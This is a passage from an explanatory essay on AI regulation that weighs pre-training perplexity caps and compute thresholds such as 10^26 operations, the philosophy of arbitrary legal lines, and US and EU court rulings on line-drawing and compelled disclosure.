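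Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pre-training. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train.

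A limit on pre-training loss would miss much of the progress in OpenAI's models. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The leading models' scores have risen by about 16.6 points a year, so reinforcement learning and other later work added about 16 months of progress that loss did not reflect. Mowshowitz similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

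Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap would slow progress. It fits a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. On these figures, a cap would at most halve the pace, with a plausible range from about a third to three quarters of the current rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Developers under a cap would also put more effort into later training, which would reduce the slowdown. He says halving the pace could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

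Differences in how companies' models split text distort comparisons of perplexity per token, but they are easy to correct. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict and the perplexity per token is lower. If two models have the same total error of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities are 1.54 and 1.11, and the second looks far closer to any limit. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly said the adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Ivanov also adjusted for the difference in tokens and found that his result hardly changed whether he used web pages, computer code or other text.

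Gaming is a more serious problem, because a developer facing a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in real text, but it could be extremely capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, though he thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures. An outside tester with access to the model before its later training could run it on text the developer had not seen and look for odd gaps such as the missing Z. This would catch crude tricks, but developers could still manipulate perplexity in a way that nobody can manipulate the weight of plutonium.

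No one has yet linked perplexity to any particular harm either. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The case for stopping near 0.7 is that earlier improvements in prediction came with surprises, and the tools for detecting surprises are weakening. This supports a limit slightly beyond the best existing models, much like the 10^26 that White House officials chose, but it does not favour 0.70 over 0.68.

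The milestone for lifting the limit therefore matters more than the number, because the milestone determines how long the limit lasts. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that algorithms would keep improving while developers waited. If the limit covered only pre-training, a developer that stopped for a year could use a year of improved methods in its next run. He would restrict AI research itself, preferably by capping compute.

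## Answering the charge that the line is arbitrary

A critic can call a log-perplexity limit of 0.70 or a compute threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary. Whether the complaint is serious depends on which of three things the critic means by "arbitrary."

### Undetermined, irrelevant or rigged

Nearly every number in law is undetermined, meaning that the reasons for the rule don't require exactly that number. Legislators who want responsible drivers have good reasons to set a minimum age somewhere in the teens, but none of those reasons favors 16 over 16 and a month. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, and 31 would have worked as well.

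A number can also be irrelevant to the rule's purpose. A law against the misuse of AI for weapons would have this fault if it covered only developers with more than 50 employees, since 40 people can train a dangerous model. Relevance can also fade after a law passes. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI predict that any threshold will become obsolete, because large models may prove harmless, small ones may become dangerous, or both. They made this prediction in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments to the group writing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

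Finally, a threshold can be rigged. Suppose a well-connected company's largest model used 4.1 × 10^25 operations and a bill sets the threshold at 4.2 × 10^25. The drafters have helped that company for a reason they would not want to give in public.

An explicit exemption is written in the bill, where opponents can read and dispute it. Arnold and Bernardo recommend that legislators consider such exemptions for start-ups, open-source developers and social service providers, among others. They observe that arguments about a threshold often stall over its burden on one class of developer, when exempting that class would be simpler than moving the threshold. The House draft exempts developers earning $50 million or less.

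In 2023 the White House wanted a threshold that would exclude every existing model. This looks a little like rigging, because it spared the companies that had already released large models. But it spared them all equally, and they were the most likely to cross the line with their next models.

It is fair to blame legislators for choosing an irrelevant or rigged number, because they can avoid doing so. An undetermined number is unavoidable, since any alternative to 10^26 would be undetermined too. Judges have their own tests for an arbitrary line, but for a legislator the question is whether the number serves its purpose and whether the drafters can openly give their reasons for it.

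### The paradox of the heap

The objection about neighbouring models is a version of a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) (the name comes from the Greek for "heap") sets out several forms of the argument. Applied to AI, it runs:

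1. A model trained with one operation needs no oversight.
2. For any number n, if a model trained with n operations needs no oversight, neither does a model trained with n + 1.
3. Therefore no model needs oversight, however much compute its developer used.

The argument also works in reverse. If a model trained with 10^30 operations needs oversight, and removing one operation never changes that, then a model trained with one operation needs it too. Anyone who uses this reasoning against a line at 10^26 must also accept that the law should cover every model.

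Premise 2 is false if "needs oversight" means "is subject to legal duties". California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it imposes no duties for a model trained with exactly 10^26 but does for a model trained with one more. This boundary is exact, and anyone can look it up. Most philosophers disagree, but epistemicists think that even a word like "heap" has an exact boundary, which nobody can discover.

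If "needs oversight" refers to danger, premise 2 is almost true, but its small error adds up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.1% for a model trained with 10^25 operations to 1% for one trained with 10^26. There are 9 × 10^25 single-operation steps between them, so each step adds an average of 10^-28 to the chance. Ignoring one step is sensible, but ignoring all of them means ignoring a tenfold rise. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington compares this reasoning to that of a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate makes.

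A careful critic can restate premise 2 as the claim that a legislature justified in exempting one model must also be justified in exempting a nearly identical one. Supervaluationism helps answer this version. Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making a vague word exact, called admissible precisifications. Each gives "heap" a boundary, but the boundaries fall in different places. So it is true that a boundary exists, although it is not true of any particular number that the boundary must be there.

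Any acceptable threshold will separate some pair of nearly identical models, but no particular pair has to be separated. A legislature can justify having a threshold, and choosing one from the acceptable set, without finding an important difference between the models just above and just below it. A company that objects because a nearly identical model falls on the other side is asking for a kind of reason that no legislature could give, wherever it drew the line.

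### Where the speed-limit comparison holds

Arnold and Bernardo concede that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is partly arbitrary, since a limit of 66 could have served instead. They still defend thresholds, arguing that governments set such limits in every other field.

The comparison with speed limits is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. A car at 66 miles per hour has only about 3% more energy in a crash than a car at 65, yet few people think a speeding ticket wrongs the driver, who knew the limit and could have obeyed it by adding about a minute and a half to every hundred miles. Similarly, an AI developer plans its compute before training, so a company that used 1.01 × 10^26 operations could have stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 and trained a model almost as capable. Because the line is so easy to avoid, it is more of a problem for the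 regulator than for the developer.

The comparison with speed limits is weaker as a defence of the number itself. Highway agencies can compare crash records on the same road before and after a change in the limit, but no comparable records exist of catastrophes caused by models above and below 10^26 operations. Driving at 65 miles per hour will also be about as dangerous next year as it is now, whereas better algorithms keep making models trained with 10^26 operations more capable.

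Speeding fines are usually small just above the limit and often rise with speed, while a company with more than $500 million in revenue acquires all its duties under the Illinois act at once.

California's vehicle code also forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, whatever the posted limit, so a driver doing 60 in thick fog can be breaking the law. The state's AI statute has no equivalent rule for a dangerous model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The speed limit therefore shows that a state may draw a line whose exact position is not determined and enforce it between nearly identical cases, but it gives no reason to think that 10^26 is a good place for the line.

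### Why rules misfit, and when they are worth it

Any rule will fit some cases badly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not cover bears or pigs. Even a rule that once fitted its purpose perfectly may fit a new case badly, because its drafter could not have imagined every case.

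If the restaurant told its staff to set the sign aside whenever the reasons for the ban did not apply, the sign would be what Schauer calls a rule of thumb. A real rule is "entrenched", meaning that people follow it even when it works against its purpose. Pointing to a harmless model above 10^26 therefore shows only that the threshold is a rule. The critic still has to show that the threshold misclassifies too many models or that its errors are too serious.

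Schauer's main reason for accepting that rules fit some cases badly is that rules allocate power. A police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour measures speeds but has no say in which speeds are unlawful, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides almost entirely what counts as unsafe. American frontier laws similarly limit both regulators and companies. A regulator who dislikes a company cannot declare its model trained with 10^24 operations a frontier model, and a company whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations cannot get an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless.

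European law is less entrenched, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the line. Schauer notes that exempting a guide dog from a ban on dogs seems a smaller use of authority than extending the ban to bears. By the same reasoning, the Commission's power to add models needs tighter limits than its power to exempt them. But he adds that this depends on whether one worries more about officials acting wrongly or failing to act, and people who expect a catastrophe worry more about failure to act.

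Economists ask when a rule is cheaper. To the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, the difference between a rule and a standard is one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone it might cover has to guess what it requires and an official has to work out the answer for each case. People are also likelier to comply with a law whose meaning they can find out cheaply. The more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for a rule:

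a rule is cheaper if the number of cases > the extra cost of writing the rule ÷ the saving per case

If a well-researched compute threshold cost $9 million more to write than a standard such as "models that pose a serious danger", but saved $95,000 on each model classified, it would pay for itself after about 95 models. These figures are invented.

Kaplow's argument might seem to count against a frontier threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. At ten runs a year, the threshold would take nearly a decade to repay its cost and would be out of date long before then. A regulator could instead judge each of the ten models individually.

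But a threshold also classifies every model below it. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations. Under a standard, all their developers would have to ask whether they were covered, perhaps with a lawyer's help. On the invented figures, a numerical threshold would save them more than $30 million in total. Arnold and Bernardo add that models usually differ so much in compute that a developer can tell immediately which side of the line its model is on.

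So Kaplow's test favours a number for deciding which companies the law covers and a standard for deciding what those few companies must do. The House draft roughly follows this division, using 10^26 to set its scope and relying on auditors' judgment for its substantive requirements.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated laws. If a law with a compute threshold also covered models below the threshold that match those above it on published tests, it would still be a rule, though a more complicated one that misclassified fewer models. Critics who compare a one-number rule with a perfectly applied standard overlook the mistakes officials would make in applying a real standard.

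Kaplow assumes that somebody does the research before writing the rule. The officials who adopted 10^26 as a stopgap in 2023 skipped most of it. This made the rule easier to write, but the effort they saved has to be weighed against any errors in the number.

### Kolber's objection

Adam Kolber makes the most searching criticism of lines like these in *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021). In his example, a hundred women stand in order of height and you have to mark where the tall ones begin, without being told whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or able to play professional basketball. Any mark you make is meaningless, and worse than that if the women on one side of it will go to prison.

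Kolber thinks the law regularly asks people to draw lines without the information they need. Jurors may have to decide whether a driver who killed someone was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter, and judges ordinarily don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. Kolber argues that to draw a line well, people need a shared way of measuring what it divides, or at least knowledge of what happens to the cases on each side. Someone with neither can't explain why the line shouldn't be elsewhere.

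Kolber also objects to the size of the jump at the line. In a "smooth" law, a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the result. In a "bumpy" one, a small change sometimes has no effect and sometimes has an enormous one. American courts used to deny compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault, so a victim who was 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss got nothing. Under the purest form of the rule that most states have since adopted, the same victim gets $99,000. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) accepts that the law must draw lines but denies that crossing one must change the result so much, and thinks punishment should work more like a dimmer than an on-off switch. Bumpy laws also magnify mistakes, because people near a slightly misplaced line get a very wrong result.

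The frontier laws are open to both criticisms. Legislators did not estimate how dangerous a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is compared with one at 1.1 × 10^26, and in Illinois the two would face very different duties.

Kolber's warning against borrowing a line from a rule with different consequences also applies here. If one family grounds a child for a day and another for a month, the conduct that earns grounding in one home is no guide to what should earn it in the other. Judges make this mistake, he argues, when they cite another state's murder cases without checking that state's sentences. President Biden's order attached 10^26 to reports to the government, while Illinois attached it to yearly audits, so the order's use of the number is very weak evidence that the number suits the Illinois requirement.

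A line can also keep its name while what it covers changes. In *United States v. Watson* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a postal inspector's warrantless arrest of a man for possessing stolen mail, a felony, relying partly on the common-law rule that officers need no warrant to arrest felons. Justice Marshall objected that "felony" had once covered far fewer crimes, and that even kidnapping had been a misdemeanour. While the felony rule came to cover more crimes, the 10^26 threshold has come to leave out more capable models, because the number has stayed the same as the models below it have improved.

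Kolber does not conclude that smooth laws are always better. He says it is hard to think of a better line for arrests than the one between felonies and misdemeanours, because police officers need a rule they can apply quickly. He thinks a law's shape should depend on the best theory of its purpose, once practical drawbacks are taken into account.

### A floor, a ceiling and a convention

Most of Kolber's examples come from criminal law, where many people think punishment should match how blameworthy the offender is. On that view, a large jump in punishment for a small difference in blame wrongs the offender. An AI regulator instead has to decide whether a model is worth examining, which is a yes-or-no question. Oversight is not a punishment, and no developer deserves an audit in proportion to its compute.

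If the line is roughly right, a small mistake in placing it also costs the public little, because overseeing models near it is worth about what it costs. In the invented example used earlier, oversight cost $2 million a model and paid for itself when the chance of harm was above 0.08%. Wrongly exempting a model with a 0.09% chance would cost the public only $250,000 on average.

The exempted company, however, would save the whole $2 million, and its rival just above the line would not. So Kolber's objection to bumpiness still holds as a complaint about fairness between competitors, and it gets stronger as the duties get heavier. A legislature can answer it only by making the jump smaller, for instance with graduated duties. Even a smooth schedule would contain undetermined numbers, because somebody has to choose where the duties begin and how fast they rise. But a mistake in those numbers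 would do less harm to any one company.

A defender of a threshold does not need to supply the values on each side of the line that Kolber demands. Nobody can say how much more dangerous the second of two neighbouring models is, but people can often compare models that are far apart. Suppose that developers train hundreds of models a year with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, that the agency has staff to read a few dozen reports, and that testers have found one model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that gives serious help with weapons. A line below 10^24 would produce more reports than the agency could read, and a line above 3 × 10^26 would exempt a model known to be dangerous, so the defensible range lies between those two figures.

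The evidence does not favor any one number inside that range, so the legislature has to choose one by convention. Developers and regulators need a single number they can all recognize, and a slightly worse number is better for them than none. Round numbers work well because they are memorable and hard to rig. A threshold of 4.2 × 10^25 would make readers wonder whether it was set to spare a developer who had trained a model at 4.1 × 10^25, a suspicion that 10^25 would not raise. But powers of ten are far apart, so a legislature should also consider numbers like 3 × 10^25, which is nearly as easy to remember.

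Calling the line a convention is a weaker defence than it may look, because a convention can still have winners and losers. Moving the line from one end of the range to the other could bring dozens more companies under the regulation. Evidence does not settle that choice. Legislators make it by judgment and answer to voters for it, as they do with a tax rate, and they should say so instead of presenting the number as a scientific finding.

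A critic can raise the heap paradox again and ask why the range's floor is 10^24 and not 1.1 × 10^24. The defender does not need an exact answer, because some numbers are clearly inside the range even if its ends are vague. This is a reason to choose a threshold some distance from either end.

The range also narrows as algorithms improve. The ceiling falls, but the floor depends on how many reports the staff can read, so it does not fall in the same way. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the ceiling in the example reaches the floor after a little over five years, and no compute threshold is defensible on its own after that. The legislature then has to hire more staff or use a second measure. This is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any threshold in law must be open to change. Adding a duty also changes the range, so a legislature that adds an audit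 requirement at the same threshold has to work out a new floor.

Kolber's objection is strongest where nobody has evidence for one end of the range. No one has found a model capable of causing human extinction, so no test result sets an upper bound on the treaty limits that MIRI and others propose.

A regulator can now answer the company whose model used 1.01 × 10^26 operations. There are good reasons to draw the line somewhere within a range, and the company's model falls inside that range. The legislature chose a point in the range openly, before the company trained its model and without any particular company in mind. Wherever it had drawn the line, some company just above it could have made the same complaint. If the audit is too heavy for a model so close to the line, that is a reason to make the audit lighter.

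### Questions to put to a proposed line

- What happens to a developer that crosses the line, and did the drafters choose the number with that duty in mind? If they borrowed it from another law, what did crossing the line trigger there?
- Which number would be clearly too low, and which clearly too high? What is the evidence for each? Someone who can answer only half of this has a floor or a ceiling, but no range.
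- Would the argument for this number support one ten times larger or smaller just as well? If so, it is an argument for having a line somewhere.
- Which companies are just below the line, and who suggested the number? If the line is meant to spare a particular group, why does the text not exempt that group openly?
- How many developers have to work out whether the law covers them? If there are only five, an official could judge each case.
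- What happens to a harmless model above the line and to a dangerous one below it? Who can correct each mistake, and how quickly?
- At the current rate of progress, when will the line fall outside its range, and who is responsible for noticing?

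## Checking whether the line would survive in court

A company that trained a model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations may reject the legislature's reasons for a 10^26 threshold and sue. The judge will not ask whether 10^26 was the best number. An American judge looks first at who chose it, because legislatures get far more latitude than agencies, and then at whether the rule restricts a constitutional right such as free speech. European judges expect more of a legislature. If the government wins, the ruling shows only that the threshold is legal, not that it is well placed.

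### Lines drawn by an American legislature

Kentucky once taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, but only if the debt ran for five years or more. A utility that owed about $37,600 in tax on $18.8 million of thirty-year bonds argued that this distinction violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the utility by five votes to four.

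Justice Sutherland, for the majority, pointed out that two loans could be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59. Kentucky could charge more for recording the longer loan, because that privilege was worth more, but it could not charge one borrower and exempt the other. Like Kolber, Sutherland objected to the size of the jump.

Justice Holmes dissented. He wrote that wherever the law separates two extremes, such as childhood and maturity, somebody has to fix a point between them, and that any point looks arbitrary to a reader who forgets that one is needed. He concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". He also defended this particular line on the ground that long loans were typically large deals in the money market, while short ones went to needy borrowers. Justice Brandeis listed equally fine distinctions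 that courts had upheld, including a law that let only railways less than 50 miles long heat their carriages with stoves.

The Holmes opinion that people quote in defence of AI thresholds was a dissent, but the Court later adopted his position and then went well beyond it.

In *Vance v. Bradley* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made Foreign Service staff retire at 60, while civil servants doing similar work abroad could stay on. The staff produced affidavits that age had little to do with performance, including one from a former chief psychiatrist of the Peace Corps. The government won without producing evidence that older staff did worse. The challengers had to show that the facts behind the law "could not reasonably be conceived to be true by the governmental decisionmaker", and the Court accepted a line that caught some fit people and missed some unfit ones.

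The staff had also conceded that Congress could perhaps have chosen 70. They therefore accepted that age matters at some point and disputed only where to draw the line, which the U.S. Supreme Court left to Congress. At oral argument, one justice had remarked that the judges could hardly substitute 70 "out of the air". An AI company that sued for a line at 10^27 instead of 10^26 would be making much the same concession about compute.

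The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications* (1993) goes furthest. Congress had required cable television operators to get a local franchise, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership and didn't use public land. An appeals court asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, for facts to justify the distinction. The FCC replied that it was "unaware of any desirable policy" behind it, apart from what one of the judges had suggested.

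The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It suggested reasons Congress might have had, such as a landlord's power to bargain for all the tenants at once, and held that nobody had to prove Congress had acted on them. A legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence", and where it has to draw a line, the exact position is "virtually unreviewable". Justice Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that the Court's test was "tantamount to no review at all".

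Under this test the company at 1.01 × 10^26 would almost certainly lose. A judge could imagine several reasons for California's number without evidence. Training runs above it cost tens of millions of dollars, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them, and models above it tend to be more capable. The complaint that the line misses small distilled models would fail too, since a legislature may deal with a problem in stages. But a judge could say nearly all of this about 10^25 or 10^27 as well, so winning the case would not show which of the three is right.

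Courts occasionally strike down a line that a legislature has drawn, usually because it has no connection to its purpose or because hostility explains it. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people, after finding that Congress had wanted to keep "hippies" out of the programme. A court might likewise strike down a threshold that legislators set to punish one AI company they disliked, if the company could prove that motive. A state law can also fail for reasons unrelated to its threshold, for instance because federal law overrides it or because it burdens trade between states too heavily.

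### Lines drawn by an American agency

The FCC's reply would have lost the case if the FCC had drawn the line itself. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it made the rule, not by reasons its lawyers think of later. The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

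Courts give agencies some extra leeway on numbers. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, said it will accept a figure that reflects informed judgment and is not patently unreasonable, but warned that an agency may not pluck a number out of thin air when percentages play a critical part in its rules. The court had applied a similar principle to individual decisions in *Chem-Haulers Inc v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, where a transport company had to show that it already provided a "substantial" service. The commission could not define that word "by whim" and needed substantial evidence for where it drew the line.

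In later cases, the challenger had to show that the agency went outside a reasonable range. In one, gas producers objected to a federal regulator's decision about which pipeline facilities counted as "gathering", a category largely exempt from federal regulation. The D.C. Circuit (2003) ruled against them because they had not shown that the regulator's dividing lines were unreasonable.

*WorldCom v. FCC* (2001) is the closest match to a compute threshold, because the FCC used a number as a proxy. It wanted to free local telephone companies from price controls where they faced competition, which is hard to measure directly, so it used the share of a company's switching offices that had a competitor's equipment installed. At 15% of offices the company could get some freedom over its prices for certain lines, and at 50% much more. The D.C. Circuit upheld these triggers. The FCC did not have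 to find the ideal percentage, only to explain how its choice related to the problem it was trying to solve.

In 2012 the FCC suspended the same triggers, which had passed court review, after concluding that they were a poor guide to where competition existed.

A number can also fail because of one assumption in its derivation. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many subscribers a single cable company could serve, so that a few large companies could not shut out new channels. The FCC reasoned that a new channel needed about 40% of the market to remain open to it. If the two largest companies both refused to carry it, together they could hold at most 60%, so the limit for each was

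(100% − 40%) ÷ 2 = 30%

In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit accepted much of this but found no evidence that two companies would act together. Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives a limit of 60%. The FCC later recalculated and again got 30%. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the court struck down that limit as arbitrary because the agency had not properly accounted for satellite television, which by then served about a third of subscribers.

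The second ruling should worry any agency that writes a compute threshold. Reasoning models and distillation arrived after the original reasoning for the threshold and undercut it, roughly as satellite companies did to the FCC's reasoning. An agency could still choose 10^26, but it would have to discuss these developments and explain why the number still made sense. It would also have to check what its statute requires it to find before setting a threshold, as OSHA learned in the benzene case.

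Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes an existing threshold must also acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new threshold is better than the old one. It needs a fuller explanation if the new threshold rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if companies have made serious commitments relying on the old one.

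The 10^26 threshold that American states copied never went through this kind of review. President Biden set it in an executive order, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with the same threshold, which would have exposed it to review, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. State legislatures then put the number in statutes, which courts review under a very lenient test.

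### Lines that restrict speech

Courts look much harder at a number when it limits a constitutional right. Vermont barred people from giving a candidate for governor more than $400 over a two-year election cycle. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006).

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit of $1,000 per election on contributions to a candidate, saying that a court has "no scalpel" for deciding whether $2,000 might work as well. Thirty years later, Justice Breyer's lead opinion in *Randall v. Sorrell* kept that principle but said that there must be some lower bound. The Vermont limits at issue were the lowest in the country, and after inflation the limit for governor was worth about a twentieth of the one in *Buckley*.

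Those warning signs led Breyer to examine the limits' effects. The limits made it hard for challengers to raise enough money to compete, applied just as tightly to political parties, and counted some of a volunteer's travel costs as a donation. They also did not rise with inflation, so they would have become stricter every year without a vote. Vermont had offered no special reason for needing such low limits. Breyer never said what the correct number would have been.

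Courts review contribution limits more strictly because giving money to a candidate is political expression and association, which the First Amendment protects. The government has to show that the limit serves an important aim and is "closely drawn" to match it. Missing evidence counted against the state in *Randall*, whereas in *Vance* it counted against the challengers, who had to disprove every plausible reason for the line.

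A compute threshold can determine which developers must speak, even though it doesn't limit anyone's speech. California's larger developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Whether courts would treat this as compelled speech is probably the most important open question about American frontier AI laws.

Two rulings from the appeals court that covers California help the companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that the state probably could not constitutionally require social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Three weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it had reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess whether online products might expose children to harmful material. Neither decision depended on where the state had set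 its threshold. An AI company could argue that describing its own "catastrophic risks" is the same kind of compelled opinion on a disputed subject, particularly where the danger is information that a model might give a user.

The state has good replies to a free-speech challenge. Courts have long allowed governments to require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial statements about what they sell, and a report that somebody stole a model's weights looks more like that than like a statement of the company's views on hate speech. Frontier AI laws also decide whom to cover by training compute and revenue, regardless of what a model says. Nor is it settled that a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

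The duties to provide contact details and incident reports should be safe in court. The duty to publish an account of how the company judges and manages catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, although the law lets the company decide what the account contains. A current case over California's mental health warnings for social media may clarify part of this. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade group NetChoice is attacking the warnings as forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. An account that a company writes itself is less open to that objection than a label the state has written.

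When free speech is at stake, courts may be suspicious of a threshold that only a few companies cross. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that laws singling out the press always receive some degree of heightened scrutiny. In 1983 it had struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, partly because the state exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of supplies. As a result, only 11 publishers paid anything, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that singled out TikTok and would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the app's size and foreign control justified treating it differently.

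Under the test in *Vance*, a legislature may leave dangerous cases out of a law. But when a law restricts speech, judges treat such gaps as a sign that the government is not seriously pursuing its stated aim. If a court applied heightened scrutiny to California's frontier law, the state would have to explain why a developer at 10^26 operations must publish a framework while one with an equally capable distilled model need not.

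*Buckley* is also a strong precedent for disclosure thresholds. The Court upheld a requirement that political committees keep records of anyone who gave more than $10 and report anyone who gave more than $100. It thought these figures were low and admitted that they might discourage some donors, but held that Congress did not have to show that it had picked the highest reasonable threshold. So if judges accept the duty to disclose, they will probably be lenient about where the threshold is set.

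### Lines in European law

European courts ask whether a rule is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and goes no further than necessary, and whether it treats comparable cases alike. When the legislature has made a complicated economic or technical choice, the courts intervene only if that choice was manifestly inappropriate. But two older cases from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, show that the legislature must still have considered the relevant facts before choosing.

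In *Spain v Council* (2006), the court annulled a reform of aid to cotton farmers that tied 35% of the money to growing cotton and paid the rest whether or not farmers grew it. The study behind the 35% figure left out labour costs when estimating whether cotton would remain profitable. The court held that the legislature must be able to show that it considered all the relevant facts, whereas an American judge applying *Beach* would not have asked for the study.

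In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's carbon market treated like cases differently by covering steel but not chemicals or aluminium. The court agreed that the industries were comparable but accepted the difference in treatment. The chemical industry had some 34,000 plants, against about 10,000 in the whole scheme at the start, so including it would have overwhelmed the administrators. Non-ferrous metals emitted about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, against 175 million for steel. The case helps anyone defending a compute threshold because the court accepted limited administrative capacity as a reason for leaving out comparable cases, though the legislature had figures to support that reason.

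The most relevant recent rulings concern the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, and only users of the hosting service count towards the 45 million. The European Commission counted all of Zalando's 83 million users. Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales.

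In September 2025 the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to the Commission, ruled against Zalando. Because Zalando could not say which of its users had seen other sellers' listings, the Commission was entitled to count all its users. An AI developer that cannot separate the operations that count towards the 10^25 threshold from those that do not may likewise have all of them counted.

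Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that a shop does not endanger society in the way a social network might. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. It agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business, because they could be expensive and technically complicated, but found the interference justified. It held that the legislature had made no manifest error in treating any platform of that size as a potential systemic risk, because a platform with more users can expose more people to illegal goods. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Justice, which considers only points of law.

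These rulings support the 10^25 threshold in the AI Act but don't settle whether it would survive a challenge. The user threshold is clearly linked to harm, because an illegal product on a platform with twice the users can reach roughly twice as many people. The legislature also tied the number to population and told the Commission to adjust it if the population changes much. Training compute is less closely linked to danger, and nothing comparable explains why the figure is 10^25. But a provider can contest the AI Act's presumption, which makes the rule easier to defend as proportionate.

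Companies did win a third case about the same law, over the procedure the Commission used to set its counting method. Large platforms pay the Commission a supervisory fee that depends on their number of users. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method for calculating user numbers in individual decisions instead of a delegated act, which is more formal and lets the European Parliament and member states object. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could redo them.

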